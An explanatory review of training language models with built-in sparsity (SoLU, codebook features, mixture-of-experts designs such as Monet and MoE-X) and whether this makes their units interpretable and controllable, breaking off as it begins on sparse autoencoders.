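# Built-in sparsity in language models: whether it makes them interpretable and controllable, and whether the results hold as models grow

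## Why neurons are hard to read, and what sparsity is meant to fix

Built-in sparsity means training a language model with most of its internal activity, or most of its connections, held at exactly zero. Since 2022, several groups have trained models this way in the hope that the models' parts will be easier to understand and adjust than those of an ordinary model.

Research on built-in sparsity belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to find out how a trained network arrives at its outputs. Developers design the training process, but they do not write the mechanism it produces and almost never know what it is. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) sets a practical standard: understanding the mechanism should let a person predict the network's behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or reach some other practical goal such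 as controlling it. Much of the field analyses models that have already been trained, while sparse training tries to produce models that are easier to analyse.

### How a transformer computes

The language models discussed here are transformers, which take text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assign every token in their vocabulary a probability of coming next. Each input token is first converted into a vector, a list of numbers called its embedding. This embedding is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel. The stream does no processing itself, and whatever one layer adds stays available to all later layers unless one of them subtracts it.

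Two sorts of layer alternate. Attention layers consist of heads, and a head moves information from one position to another: after "The keys to the cabinet", a head at the last position can bring over the fact that "keys" is plural. MLP layers (for multilayer perceptron) work on one position at a time and consist of neurons. A neuron takes a weighted sum of the stream's coordinates and passes it through a simple function to get a single number, its activation:

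a = f(w_in · x + b)

Here x is the stream vector, w_in the neuron's input weights, b a constant and f the activation function. In the simplest case f is ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. The neuron then adds a × w_out to the stream, where w_out is its output weights. An MLP layer typically has about four times as many neurons as the stream has coordinates. Meta's 8-billion-parameter model Llama-3.1-8B has 14,336 neurons in each of its 32 layers.

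After the last layer, an unembedding matrix turns the stream vector into one score per vocabulary token, and the softmax function turns the scores s into probabilities, p_i = exp(s_i) / Σ_j exp(s_j). Training lowers the loss, the average of −log p over the tokens that actually came next. Loss is therefore also used to measure how much sparsity reduces a model's capability.

A unit here is any part of a model that one tries to read on its own, such as a neuron, a channel (one coordinate of the residual stream), a single weight, or something larger. Neurons are the obvious candidates because the activation function acts on each of them separately. The coordinates of the residual stream are more arbitrary, because one could rotate the whole stream, and every matrix that touches it to compensate, without changing the model's behavior.

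### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

If every neuron responded to one recognisable thing, reading a model would be laborious but straightforward. Some neurons in image models come close, such as those that respond to curves. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) wrote in *Toy Models of Superposition* that neurons responding to one thing seemed rare in large language models. A neuron that responds to a single thing is called monosemantic, and one that responds to several unrelated things is called polysemantic.

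According to the superposition hypothesis, neurons are hard to read because a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. A feature here is a property of the input, such as "is in French". The network represents it by adding a fixed direction to its activation vector, scaled by how strongly the property holds.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the theory, works through a small example. It stores three features in two dimensions, along the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120 degrees apart. The readout for each feature is the dot product of the stored vector with that feature's direction, passed through ReLU. Any two of these directions have a dot product of −0.5, so a feature with value 1 adds −0.5 to the dot product for each of the other two before ReLU is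 applied, an effect called interference.

| Features active, each at strength 1 | Stored vector | Readouts before ReLU | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 only | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one feature is active, ReLU removes the interference and the readout is perfect. When two are active, each is read out at half its true strength. When all three are active, the stored vector is the same as for an empty input, so no decoder can tell the two inputs apart. Both coordinates are also polysemantic. The first, for example, is nonzero for all three features.

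How well this scheme works depends on how often features are active at the same time. Suppose each of the three features is active independently 1% of the time. Among inputs that activate any feature, only about one in a hundred activates two or more, so the network gains a third feature with almost no downside. If each feature is active half the time, that share rises to 57%, and the scheme is nearly useless.

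Elhage and colleagues found that small trained networks make this trade-off. They gave a network two dimensions and five features of varying importance. When the features were active all the time, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. As the features became rarer, it stored more of them in overlapping directions, up to all five in a pentagon, switching abruptly between arrangements. Language plausibly has many rare features. For example, they note that language models have information about several of the paper's authors, who presumably come up far less than once in a million tokens.

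That is a demonstration in toy networks and an argument by analogy for large ones. It also leaves open how much of the polysemanticity in real models comes from superposition, because polysemanticity can have other causes. Two features can be at right angles in a two-dimensional space but rotated 45 degrees from the neurons' axes. Each neuron then responds to both features, but the features don't overlap, and rotating the coordinates separates them without loss. Training can also produce mixed neurons by accident. Lecomte and colleagues, whose 2024 work Shi and colleagues review, studied networks with enough room to give every feature its own dimension. Random starting weights sometimes put several features on the same neuron anyway, and regularisation or noise in training kept them there. Some computations also use mixed neurons. For example, a layer can multiply x by y by approximating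 (x + y)² and (x − y)² and taking a quarter of the difference. Its neurons then respond to both inputs, so an observer who expects separate neurons for x and y will call them polysemantic.

Shi and colleagues report that nobody has measured the relative share of these causes in a trained model. The share matters for sparse training. A constraint that aligns features with neurons would fix the rotated case, where the model already has enough room for its features. If the model has too little room, it must become bigger, drop features, or keep making them share neurons. In 2026, researchers including Arora, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, also disputed the premise that ordinary neurons are mostly unreadable.

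### What each kind of sparsity sets to zero

The usual count of sparsity is the L0 "norm", which is simply the number of nonzero entries in a vector or matrix. A common way to fix it for activations is TopK, an operation that keeps the K largest values in a vector z and sets the rest to zero:

TopK(z)_i = z_i if z_i is among the K largest entries of z, and 0 otherwise

Barring ties and zeros among the survivors, the output has an L0 of exactly K.

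A toy MLP layer with four stream channels and eight neurons has 64 weights, because each neuron has four input weights and four output weights. On one token, an ordinary dense version produces the activations 0.2, 3.1, 0.4, 0, 1.7, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3.

| Kind of sparsity | Neuron activations on this token | Nonzero weights in the layer |
|---|---|---|
| None (dense) | 0.2, 3.1, 0.4, 0, 1.7, 0.1, 0.6, 0.3 | 64 |
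| Activation sparsity, TopK with K = 2 | 0, 3.1, 0, 0, 1.7, 0, 0, 0 | 64 |
| Weight sparsity, one input and one output weight per neuron | any of the eight may be nonzero | 16 |
| Expert sparsity, four experts of two neurons, one chosen | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1.7, 0.1, 0, 0 | 64, of which this token uses 16 |

With activation sparsity, the two active neurons in the example can change with each token. With weight sparsity, the same 48 connections are missing for every input. Expert sparsity, used in mixture-of-experts models, relies on a small router to choose which block of neurons runs, and in the example the router skipped the block with the strongest neuron. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) classes such models as weight-dense because the weights of the idle experts still exist.

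A different approach, routing through named concepts, adds a layer of units whose meanings the designers fix in advance. The layer might produce a list of scores for "legal text", "negation", "past tense" and so on, with all but two of them at zero, and the model would predict the next token from that list alone. The rest of the network can remain dense. The idea comes from the concept-bottleneck models of 2020, which Sharkey and colleagues list among systems that are interpretable by design.

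The reasons to expect one concept per unit vary between sparsity methods. Under a TopK limit, a concept spread over five neurons uses five of the K active neurons allowed, while a concept with its own neuron uses one, so the limit favors concentrating each concept in one neuron. But two concepts that never occur together can share a neuron without activating an extra one, and rare, unrelated concepts seldom occur together. Sharkey and colleagues note that many attempts to make activations interpretable directly have performed worse than ordinary models and still allowed "superposition to sneak through".

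Weight sparsity limits the number of connections in a model. Gao and colleagues argue that if each neuron can read from and write to only a few channels, the model has little room to spread a concept across many channels or to use more neurons than the concept needs. This does not settle whether each remaining weight has a single meaning. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) starts from the problem that one weight can take part in many circuits and contribute differently to each.

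The argument for experts is about compute. Elhage and colleagues point out that neurons useful for German don't need to run on French text. If a model used compute only for the neurons that fire, one could split a polysemantic neuron into several dedicated ones without using more compute, and superposition would lose most of its advantage. Real mixture-of-experts models only approximate this, because whole blocks of neurons switch on together. Models with named concepts don't need this incentive to separate concepts, since training ties each unit to its label, but one still has to check that the unit behaves as the label suggests.

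These designs can be combined. Gao and colleagues' sparsest models keep about one weight in a thousand nonzero and also limit nonzero activations to about one in four.

Elhage and colleagues could easily remove superposition from their toy networks by adding a loss penalty on the total size of the activations, but the networks then predicted less well. They expected the same in real models, because a network with superposition may perform as well as a monosemantic one several times its width. The other approach is to leave the model unchanged and train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the model's activations as a sum of a few learned features.

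### From a label to an explanation

Papers in this area use "interpretable" for results of very different strength. In the weakest sense, a unit is interpretable if someone can describe what it fires on, such as legal language. People cannot describe hundreds of thousands of neurons by hand, so Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) automated the task with GPT-4 in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. GPT-4 is given text excerpts with a neuron's activations and writes a short description. From the description alone, it then predicts how strongly the neuron will fire on each token of some text. The score measures how well these predictions track the real activations. OpenAI released descriptions and scores for every neuron in GPT-2, an older and much smaller model than GPT-4. Only 5,203 of the roughly 307,000 neurons received a description that accounted for more than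 half of the variation in their activity.

A good score is weaker evidence than it looks. Elhage and colleagues observed that a neuron's strongest activations often share one theme while its weaker ones are mixed, so a test that relies on the strongest examples can make the neuron seem more interpretable than it is. People also see themes easily, even in random directions. In 2021 work that both reviews discuss, Bolukbasi and colleagues found coherent patterns among the top examples for random directions about as often as for trained neurons, and their annotators gave the same direction different meanings when the examples came from a different dataset. Scores from different papers may not be comparable either, since *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* alone introduces five new scoring methods. A description of when a neuron fires also doesn't show whether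 its firing affects the output.

To find that out, researchers switch units off, which they call ablation. Zero ablation sets the unit to 0, and mean ablation sets it to its average over a large body of text. For a neuron that normally sits near 3 and reads 3.4 on the current token, mean ablation removes the 0.4 specific to this token, while zero ablation also removes the baseline of 3, which the rest of the network may rely on. Zeroing can therefore make a unit look more important than it is.

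Ablation is the main tool for testing the next, stronger claim, that a small circuit reproduces a behaviour. A circuit is a small set of units and connections said to carry out the behaviour. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear example from an ordinary dense model, Llama-3.1-8B, in which six neurons across six layers promote words that start with a vowel after the article "an". The researchers ablated neurons on 8,000 prompts ending in "an" and measured the change in next-token probabilities by KL divergence, Σ p log(p/q), which is zero when the distribution q after ablation equals the original p. Zeroing the six neurons gave a median divergence of 4.99, whereas zeroing six random neurons left most predictions almost unchanged, so the six are necessary for the behaviour. The researchers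 then kept the six, along with four neurons that are influential on a large share of all prompts, and zeroed the rest of the 86,016 neurons in those layers. The median divergence was 0.053, so within those layers the six are close to sufficient.

This result covers only those layers. All the attention heads and the other 26 MLP layers kept running, so it explains only one component of the behaviour. The neurons are also redundant: removing any single one does almost no damage, so a researcher who ablated them one at a time would have concluded that none of them mattered.

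A circuit that reproduces a model's output may still be a poor explanation of the model. An explanation is faithful if it matches what the intact model computes, not only its output on the test prompts. Cutting away most of a network creates a different network, and a search through enough subsets may turn up one that gets the right answers through a computation the full model does not use. Shi and colleagues reserve the top level of their scale of evidence for explanations that predict internal and behavioural effects they were not fitted to, and place a substitute that preserves the model's behaviour at a lower level. Sharkey and colleagues suggest several tests of faithfulness, such as using the explanation to predict unusual failures. Another test is to build a replacement part by hand, as Cammarata and colleagues did in 2020 for the curve detectors of an image model.

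Control is a separate claim again: changing a unit changes the output as predicted. The general operation is steering. While the model runs, one replaces an activation vector x with

x′ = x + αv

where v is a direction associated with some concept and α sets the strength. The direction may be a single neuron's output weights, a learned feature, or the difference between average activations on two sets of texts. A negative α suppresses the concept. Since a large enough push will change almost any output, the informative questions are whether the change is the intended one, whether the text stays coherent, and whether a plain instruction in the prompt would have done as well. Sharkey and colleagues treat that kind of comparison, on tasks the researchers did not pick for their convenience, as the highest standard for an interpretability tool, and found it uncommon.

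Each of these claims can hold on the prompts used to find the unit and fail on others. A circuit that closes quotation marks in short snippets of code may fail on long files, or the same neurons may do something else in prose. The "an" prompts are a fair test of this because the researchers sampled them without regard to whether the six neurons had passed on them before. The sample included exceptions, such as stock phrases like "to give you an example", where the ablation often changed little.

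A "larger" model can mean several things. A sparse model can gain total parameters while its number of nonzero parameters (its L0) stays fixed, as when Gao and colleagues widened their models. A mixture-of-experts model has a total parameter count and a much smaller count of parameters used on any given token. Training data can grow too. Because sparsity reduces capability, a dense model with the same number of parameters will usually predict text better than a sparse one. The fairer comparison is often with a loss-matched baseline, a dense model that predicts text as well as the sparse one and may be far smaller. A model can grow in all of these ways while the test stays as easy as deciding whether a Python string should close with a single or a double quotation mark, one of the 20 tasks on which Gao and colleagues measured their circuits.

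## The first models trained to be sparse: softmax linear units, codebooks and experts, 2022 to 2026

In June 2022, Elhage, Hume and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tried to make neurons more readable by changing one function in the MLP layers (*Softmax Linear Units*). They trained models with the new function at sizes up to about 50 billion parameters. Most later experiments with built-in sparsity used far smaller models.

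### Softmax linear units

Many transformers use an activation function called GeLU, which is approximately x · sigmoid(1.7x) and acts on each neuron separately. The Anthropic team replaced the sigmoid with a softmax over the neurons in the layer:

SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)

Each neuron's output now depends on how strongly the others fire. For the input (4, 1, 4, 1), softmax gives the shares (0.476, 0.024, 0.476, 0.024), and multiplying each input by its share gives about (1.9, 0.02, 1.9, 0.02). The strong neurons go from four times as active as the weak ones to about eighty times as active. A feature with its own neuron is almost unchanged, since (4, 0, 0, 0) becomes (3.8, 0, 0, 0), but a feature spread over four neurons shrinks from (1, 1, 1, 1) to (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25). SoLU makes activations only approximately sparse, because it sets none of them to exactly zero.

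With SoLU alone, models performed like ordinary models 30–50% smaller, and the loss was greater in larger models. The team then followed the SoLU with layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean of the activations and divides by their standard deviation. With this addition, the models performed like ordinary ones 0.95 to 1.05 times their size.

Some of the authors measured readability by rating neurons by hand. At each of five model sizes, they rated 60 random neurons from the SoLU model and 60 from an ordinary one, without knowing which model each came from. For each neuron, raters looked at about 20 snippets of text on which it fired strongly, and had one to two minutes to find a single rule that explained at least 80% of the strongest firings. At 1, 16, 24 and 40 layers, they found a rule for about 60% of SoLU neurons and about 35% of ordinary ones. At 64 layers (50 billion parameters),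 the shares were 42% and 33%.

With 60 neurons rated per model, 42% and 33% correspond to 25 and 20 neurons, a difference that chance could easily produce. The gain was still strong at 12 billion parameters and shrank only above that size. Elhage and colleagues suggested that neurons in the largest model may represent more sophisticated concepts, which take longer than two minutes to recognise, or that something about very deep models weakens the effect of SoLU, but they didn't have the data to tell which. They also rated a 16-layer model that had the extra normalisation but no SoLU. It scored about halfway between the standard and SoLU models, so SoLU explains only part of the gain.

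The normalisation can also hide features from people reading the activations. Suppose a feature sits on two neurons as (1, 1, 0, 0). SoLU shrinks it to about (0.37, 0.37, 0, 0), which looks negligible next to an activation of 3.8. Layer normalisation then turns it into (1, 1, −1, −1), the same result it would give for (4, 4, 0, 0). Later layers therefore receive the feature at full strength, while a person reading the activations before the normalisation, as the raters did, sees only small numbers. The researchers suspected that much of the recovered performance came from features "smuggled" through like this. One of them sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right". After the normalisation, its weak activations were much more likely to be unrelated to either word. This check was informal and not blinded, but the effect was large.

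The SoLU ratings are now mainly of historical interest. In a later note on the paper, the team wrote that it had become more pessimistic about the rating method because the method covers only strong activations. That is a serious problem for SoLU, which is designed to make strong activations cleaner. SoLU also scored lower than an ordinary model in a later test on different data. In *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) trained small models on the text of chess games, where the position on the board provides known facts to look for. For each fact, they found the neuron that detected it best and recorded its F1 score, which combines precision (how often the neuron is right when it fires) with recall (the share of true cases it catches). The average was 0.306 for the SoLU model and 0.356 for the ordinary one.

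### Codebook features

Information can be hidden in small activations only if activations are free to vary in size. Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023), in *Codebook Features*, removed that freedom by inserting a codebook after the attention heads or the MLP layers of trained models and continuing training. A codebook is a list of learned vectors, called codes. For each activation vector a, the model picks the k codes with the highest cosine similarity to a and replaces a with their sum.

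If the activation is (3, 1) and the codes are (1, 0), (2, 2) and (0, 1), the cosine similarities are 0.95, 0.89 and 0.32. With k = 2, the model passes on the sum of the two most similar codes, (1, 0) + (2, 2) = (3, 2). The activation (6, 2) points in the same direction, so it also becomes (3, 2). Each code is either on or off, but combinations of codes can still carry information that no single code reveals.

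The loss-matched comparison shows how much this costs. All of the models below had further training on Wikipedia articles.

| Model | Loss | Next-token accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 410 million parameters, no codebook | 2.41 | 50.5% |
| 160 million parameters, no codebook | 2.72 | 46.8% |
| 410 million parameters, codebooks on attention, k = 8 | 2.74 | 46.7% |
| 410 million parameters, codebooks on MLP layers, k = 100 | 3.03 | 42.5% |

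Adding attention codebooks lowers accuracy about as much as cutting the model to 40% of its parameters, though Tamkin and colleagues describe the loss as modest. The loss was smaller in a one-layer model trained on children's stories, where accuracy fell from 59.3% to 57.9%.

The clearest evidence that codes are readable comes from an artificial task. The data were random walks through 100 states, with ten permitted moves from each state, and the model had 128 neurons per MLP layer. Individual codes identified individual states with an average precision of 97.1%, compared with 70.5% for the best neuron for each state at the same recall. The codes also controlled the output. When the researchers replaced the MLP codes with those of another state, the predictions moved almost entirely to that state. But these results come from a model with k = 1 in both attention and MLP layers, which made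 a valid move only 63.7% of the time, compared with 96.8% without codebooks. Raising k to 128 brought this back up to 95.8%.

For language, the team looked for codes that stayed active through most of a passage and selected by hand those that seemed to track its topic. They then switched these codes on at every token as the model generated text. In each codebook that had a code for the topic, they replaced one of the eight active codes in the milder version and all eight in the stronger version. The table gives the share of generated texts that mentioned the topic.

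| Topic | No steering | One code replaced | All codes replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video games | 2.5% | 55% | 75% |
| Football | 7.5% | 47.5% | 95% |
| Films | 27.5% | 42.5% | 90% |
| Songs | 20% | 32.5% | 85% |

These large effects show that the codes influence what the model writes. However, a simple word-based classifier counted the mentions, so the percentages don't measure whether the text stayed coherent. They also don't show whether the codes work better than naming the topic in the prompt. The experiment covered only topics, and Tamkin and colleagues left style, sentiment and logical flow to future work.

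### How a model chooses its experts

Developers of large models had little commercial reason to adopt SoLU or codebooks. Expert sparsity, by contrast, saves computation, and mixture-of-experts models are now the standard design for very large language models. If their experts turned out to be readable, developers would get interpretability from a design they already use.

In a mixture-of-experts layer, each expert is a smaller MLP. The router multiplies the stream vector by a learned matrix to get one score per expert, keeps the highest few, and turns those scores into weights. Suppose four experts get the scores 2.0, 1.0, 0.1 and −1.0 on some token and the layer uses two experts at a time. The router keeps 2.0 and 1.0, and softmax turns them into 0.73 and 0.27. The output of the layer is

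y = 0.73 · E₁(x) + 0.27 · E₂(x)

and the other two experts do not run. On the next token the scores will be different, and other experts may run. Left alone, routers tend to send nearly everything to a few experts, so developers usually add a load-balancing term to the loss that rewards spreading tokens evenly. That term matters for interpretability, because it pushes tokens towards experts for reasons that have nothing to do with their content.

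Models differ in how sparse their routing is. For each token, Mixtral-8x7B runs a quarter of the experts in each layer, and Qwen3-30B-A3B runs about 6%.

### Are ordinary experts readable?

In theory, features are less likely to share dimensions in a model with many rarely used experts. Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson tested this in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025) by adding experts to the toy models of 2022. Their networks had to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and recover them. One network was dense, and the others divided the 20 dimensions among 4, 10 or 20 experts. The dense network packed the most features into each dimension, and the number of features per dimension fell towards one as the number of experts grew.

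The paper overstates its results when it claims a gain in interpretability without a sacrifice in performance. The dense network recovered the features better at every setting, although the gap narrowed with more experts. Chaudhari and colleagues also use "monosemantic" to mean that features do not overlap, so an expert can count as monosemantic even if a rotation mixes several features in each neuron. Even by this definition, many experts were not monosemantic. Across 100 networks with ten experts each and ordinary random starting weights, 461 of the 1,000 experts represented no feature free of overlap, and 387 represented just one. Chaudhari and colleagues say it is uncertain whether the results transfer to real models, since the features were synthetic and independent and the networks had no attention.

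In 2026 two groups looked at real models and came to nearly opposite conclusions about what an expert is.

Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, compared neurons in mixture-of-experts and dense models, using 12 models and 58 concepts from grammar, LaTeX, code and ordinary text. For each concept they trained a simple classifier that could use only a limited number of neurons. If one neuron is enough, the concept has a neuron more or less to itself rather than being spread across dozens. In mixture-of-experts models, one neuron was often nearly as good as 64, while the dense models did much worse with one. Mixtral, with the least sparse routing in the study, scored lower than sparser models such as Qwen3-30B-A3B. Size doesn't seem to explain the advantage over dense models, since OLMoE, with about 1 billion active parameters out of 7 billion, beat the dense OLMo-7B.

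The method favours experts in one respect, because each expert's classifier was trained and tested only on tokens that the router had sent to that expert, so the router had already done some of the sorting. This filtering can also unbalance the sample. If 90% of the tokens reaching an expert are examples of the concept, a classifier that always answers "yes" gets an F1 score of 0.95, compared with 0.67 on a balanced sample. A fairer comparison would rebalance the classes after routing. The study also searched every layer and expert for the best result on each concept, which shows that good detectors exist for most of the 58 concepts, but a typical neuron could still be hard to interpret.

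Herbst and colleagues also argue that whole experts are interpretable. They had one language model label hundreds of experts, using passages where each expert contributed strongly to the residual stream, and had a second model score the labels on new passages. The labels more often describe narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, than broad fields such as biology. The researchers also estimated how much each expert's output raised the scores of particular next tokens. Experts tended to rank highly by this measure on prompts written to match their labels.

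In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) took each expert in OLMoE and in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and found the 20 sparse-autoencoder features that best predicted whether the router would choose it. They wrote a short description of each feature and grouped the descriptions by meaning into about 50 clusters. If an expert had one coherent subject, its 20 features should fall into one cluster. On average, they fell into 11.3 clusters in gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in OLMoE, measured at one late layer of each model. Twenty features assigned at random would fall into about 16.6 clusters.

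These experts are more coherent than chance, but not by much. A single cluster is a harsh standard, since with 50 clusters even a specialist in medicine might cover anatomy, drugs and hospital administration. The selection also gave each feature to at most one expert, which could break up related groups. Even so, eleven clusters is far more than one. Lasy and colleagues propose that experts are in superposition much as neurons are, with topics that rarely occur together sharing an expert. Load balancing may add to this, because the loss pushes the router to spread tokens over all the experts even when a training batch contains only a few subjects.

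Written descriptions of each expert, based on the features, let another model predict routing with a score of 0.49 on gpt-oss-20b, compared with 0.30 for descriptions based on token counts. On OLMoE, the score was 0.60. The descriptions therefore partly explain an expert's routing, but each is a list of unrelated things.

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because an expert contains many neurons, and each could respond to one thing while the expert as a whole responds to a dozen. The studies also chose their evidence differently. Herbst and colleagues labelled experts from the passages where they contributed most, which carries the same risk as the SoLU ratings. Lasy and colleagues used features that had to predict when the router picks an expert. Sparse routing probably makes individual neurons somewhat cleaner, but it is much less likely that one can interpret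 a standard model expert by expert. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) limit the number of active neurons directly in *Sparse Transformer*, and they also describe the units of mixture-of-experts models as still polysemantic.

### Monet: a quarter of a million small experts

If experts mix subjects because there are too few of them, adding more should help. Park, Ahn and colleagues (2025), in *Monet*, built models with 262,144 experts in every layer. Storing that many experts separately would take too much memory. Even in PEER, an earlier design whose experts have one neuron each, a million experts would need 4.3 billion parameters per layer in a model with a stream width of 2,048.

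Monet avoids this by assembling experts from halves. In one version, a layer stores 512 input halves and 512 output halves, and expert (i, j) joins input half i to output half j:

E_ij(x) = V_j · σ(U_i x + b_i) + c_j

Here U and V are weight matrices, b and c are constants and σ is the activation function. There are 512 × 512 = 262,144 such pairs. The router scores the two sets of halves separately and multiplies the results, so expert (i, j) gets the weight g_i · h_j. This keeps the compute low, because the sum over all pairs splits into two short sums, one over input halves and one over output halves. The experts are not independent, because all 262,144 are built from the same 1,024 halves. Expert (3, 7), for example, shares its input half with 511 others and its output half with another 511.

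Park and colleagues trained models of 850 million, 1.4 billion and 4.1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, along with slightly smaller dense models in the style of Meta's LLaMA. Their better version, which splits the experts lengthwise, averaged 0.453, 0.478 and 0.511 on eight benchmarks with no worked examples in the prompt, compared with 0.463, 0.484 and 0.520 for the dense models. The gap is small and did not grow much with size.

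The researchers tested the experts by deleting one subject's experts at a time and measuring accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, across 14 subject areas. They assigned an expert to a subject if the router was at least twice as likely to choose it there as in any other subject. Removing the chemistry experts lowered the chemistry score by 5.5 percentage points, and removing the biology experts lowered the biology score by 4.7. Most other scores changed by less than two points, although removing the chemistry experts also lowered the biology score by 2.4. Some deletions had little effect even on the targeted subject, with scores falling by 0.8 points in law and 1.1 in computer science.

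Deletions in the dense comparison model were much less selective. Deleting the neurons assigned to history lowered its biology score by 8.0 points, more than the 5.1 points it lost when the biology neurons were deleted. The standard mixture-of-experts model OLMoE had no experts that met the criterion for any subject, which fits the finding that its experts mix topics. However, Monet's deletions were smaller, averaging 2.2% of experts per subject against 6% of neurons in the dense model, and smaller deletions should do less damage to other subjects. MMLU also left little room for scores to fall, because Monet's 1.4-billion-parameter models scored around 35% and guessing gives 25%.

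Programming languages were a better test. In a 1.4-billion-parameter Monet trained on code, the team deleted the experts for one language at a time and measured the share of problems the model solved at least once in 100 attempts. Deleting the Python experts lowered the Python score by 30.6 points and the scores for the other five languages by 1.1 points on average. The effect was weakest for JavaScript, where deleting the experts lowered the JavaScript score by 9.1 points and the others by 1.4. This is good evidence that the experts hold something specific to a language, at least in a small model and for categories as easy to tell apart as Python and PHP.

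Toxic language was harder to isolate. The researchers removed experts whose routing scores correlated with toxic output. Removing 4.1% of experts lowered the probability of toxic output on toxic prompts from 93% to 77% and left the benchmark average unchanged at 0.478. Removing 14.4% lowered the probability to 56%, still more than half, and reduced the benchmark average to 0.467.

### MoE-X: routing to the sparsest expert

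Monet did badly in the chess experiments that Yang and colleagues used to re-test SoLU. Their paper introduced a competing design, MoE-X, which keeps the number of experts small and makes the neurons inside them sparse.

MoE-X changes both the experts and the router of a standard mixture-of-experts layer. The experts use ReLU, so many of their neurons output exactly zero, and the router picks the experts with the fewest estimated active neurons. Counting active neurons exactly would require running every expert, which a mixture-of-experts layer is designed to avoid, so the router estimates the number from the average and spread of each expert's weights. If an expert has D neurons and their inputs have mean μ and standard deviation s, the estimate is D · Φ(μ/s), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With 2,048 neurons, an expert with μ/s = 0 should have about 1,024 active and one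 with μ/s = −1 about 325, so the router would choose the second. The estimate assumes that the weights follow a normal distribution, but it worked well in practice, with a correlation stronger than −0.95 between an expert's routing score and its number of active neurons.

The chess models had eight layers. Dense models had 4,096 neurons in each MLP layer, while MoE-X and Switch, the standard mixture-of-experts model, ran two of eight experts, with 2,048 neurons per expert. Coverage is the average best F1 score described above, and reconstruction measures how well the neurons together recover the board position.

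| Model | Coverage | Reconstruction | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary dense (GELU) | 0.356 | 0.608 | 0.213 |
| Dense with ReLU | 0.312 | 0.581 | 0.215 |
| SoLU | 0.306 | 0.343 | 0.216 |
| Monet, split into input and output halves | 0.312 | 0.528 | 0.210 |
| Monet, split lengthwise | 0.283 | 0.482 | 0.212 |
| Switch | 0.424 | 0.734 | 0.212 |
| MoE-X | 0.428 | 0.840 | 0.211 |

Yang and colleagues suspect that Monet does worse because its experts share parts and so cannot work independently. The comparison doesn't quite match how Park and colleagues use Monet, because it scores neurons inside the experts, while they interpret and delete whole experts.

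MoE-X scores about the same on coverage as Switch, which was not designed to be interpretable. It does better on reconstruction, mostly because of ReLU. Adding ReLU experts to Switch raised reconstruction from 0.734 to 0.829, and adding the new router as well raised it to 0.840. The new router without ReLU gave 0.740 and slightly reduced coverage. ReLU made the dense model worse on both measures, even though sparser activations usually raised coverage in the paper's preliminary experiments.

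Width also complicates the comparison. The researchers matched the models on parameters active per token, but eight experts of 2,048 neurons give 16,384 neurons in total, four times as many as the dense layer. A score based on the best neuron for each fact tends to rise with the number of neurons. In the preliminary experiments, a plain dense model with 8,192 neurons per layer reached a coverage of 0.53, higher than any in the table. The two sets of experiments may not be directly comparable, but a dense baseline with as many neurons as MoE-X would have been informative.

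The researchers also trained two versions of MoE-X on web text, a small one with 180 million active parameters and a medium one with 555 million. Both predicted text better than the corresponding GPT-2 models, which had 124 million and 354 million parameters and so did less computation per token. To score the readability of 1,000 random neurons, the researchers used Llama-3.1-70B both to write descriptions of the neurons and to judge those descriptions. The small MoE-X scored about the same as the features of a sparse autoencoder trained on GPT-2, and the medium one scored higher.

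## Reading large models with sparse autoencoders, 2023 to 2026

The GPT-2 features that MoE-X was compared with came from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network trained on GPT-2's activations. By then, much of the field had switched from redesigning models to training SAEs on ordinary dense ones. The Anthropic group that built SoLU switched early, and Bricken, Templeton and colleagues explained why in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023).

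Bricken and colleagues had earlier trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, the limit of activation sparsity. This rules out superposition, but the neurons were still polysemantic. In their example of why, a text has one of four equally common features, A, B, C or D, each of which determines the next token, and the model has a single neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts the next token with certainty a quarter of the time and otherwise guesses among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ × ln 3 = 0.82. If it fires for either A or B, the model always guesses between two tokens and the loss is only ln 2 = 0.69, so training favours the neuron that responds to both features.

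With four neurons, each feature could have its own and the problem would disappear. The example therefore applies only when features outnumber neurons, as they do in language under the superposition hypothesis. Bricken and colleagues concluded that architectural changes could not make language models fully monosemantic.

An autoencoder avoids this particular problem because it minimises squared error. If the neuron in the example minimised the squared distance between its predicted probabilities and the correct answer, both options would score 0.5, so training would not favour mixing A with B. SAEs are also practical because they can be trained on a model that people already use without reducing that model's capability.

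### Encoding, decoding and transcoders

An SAE takes an activation vector x, such as the residual stream at one token, and turns it into a much longer vector z that is almost entirely zeros. It then tries to rebuild x from z. The version in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), by Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, works as follows:

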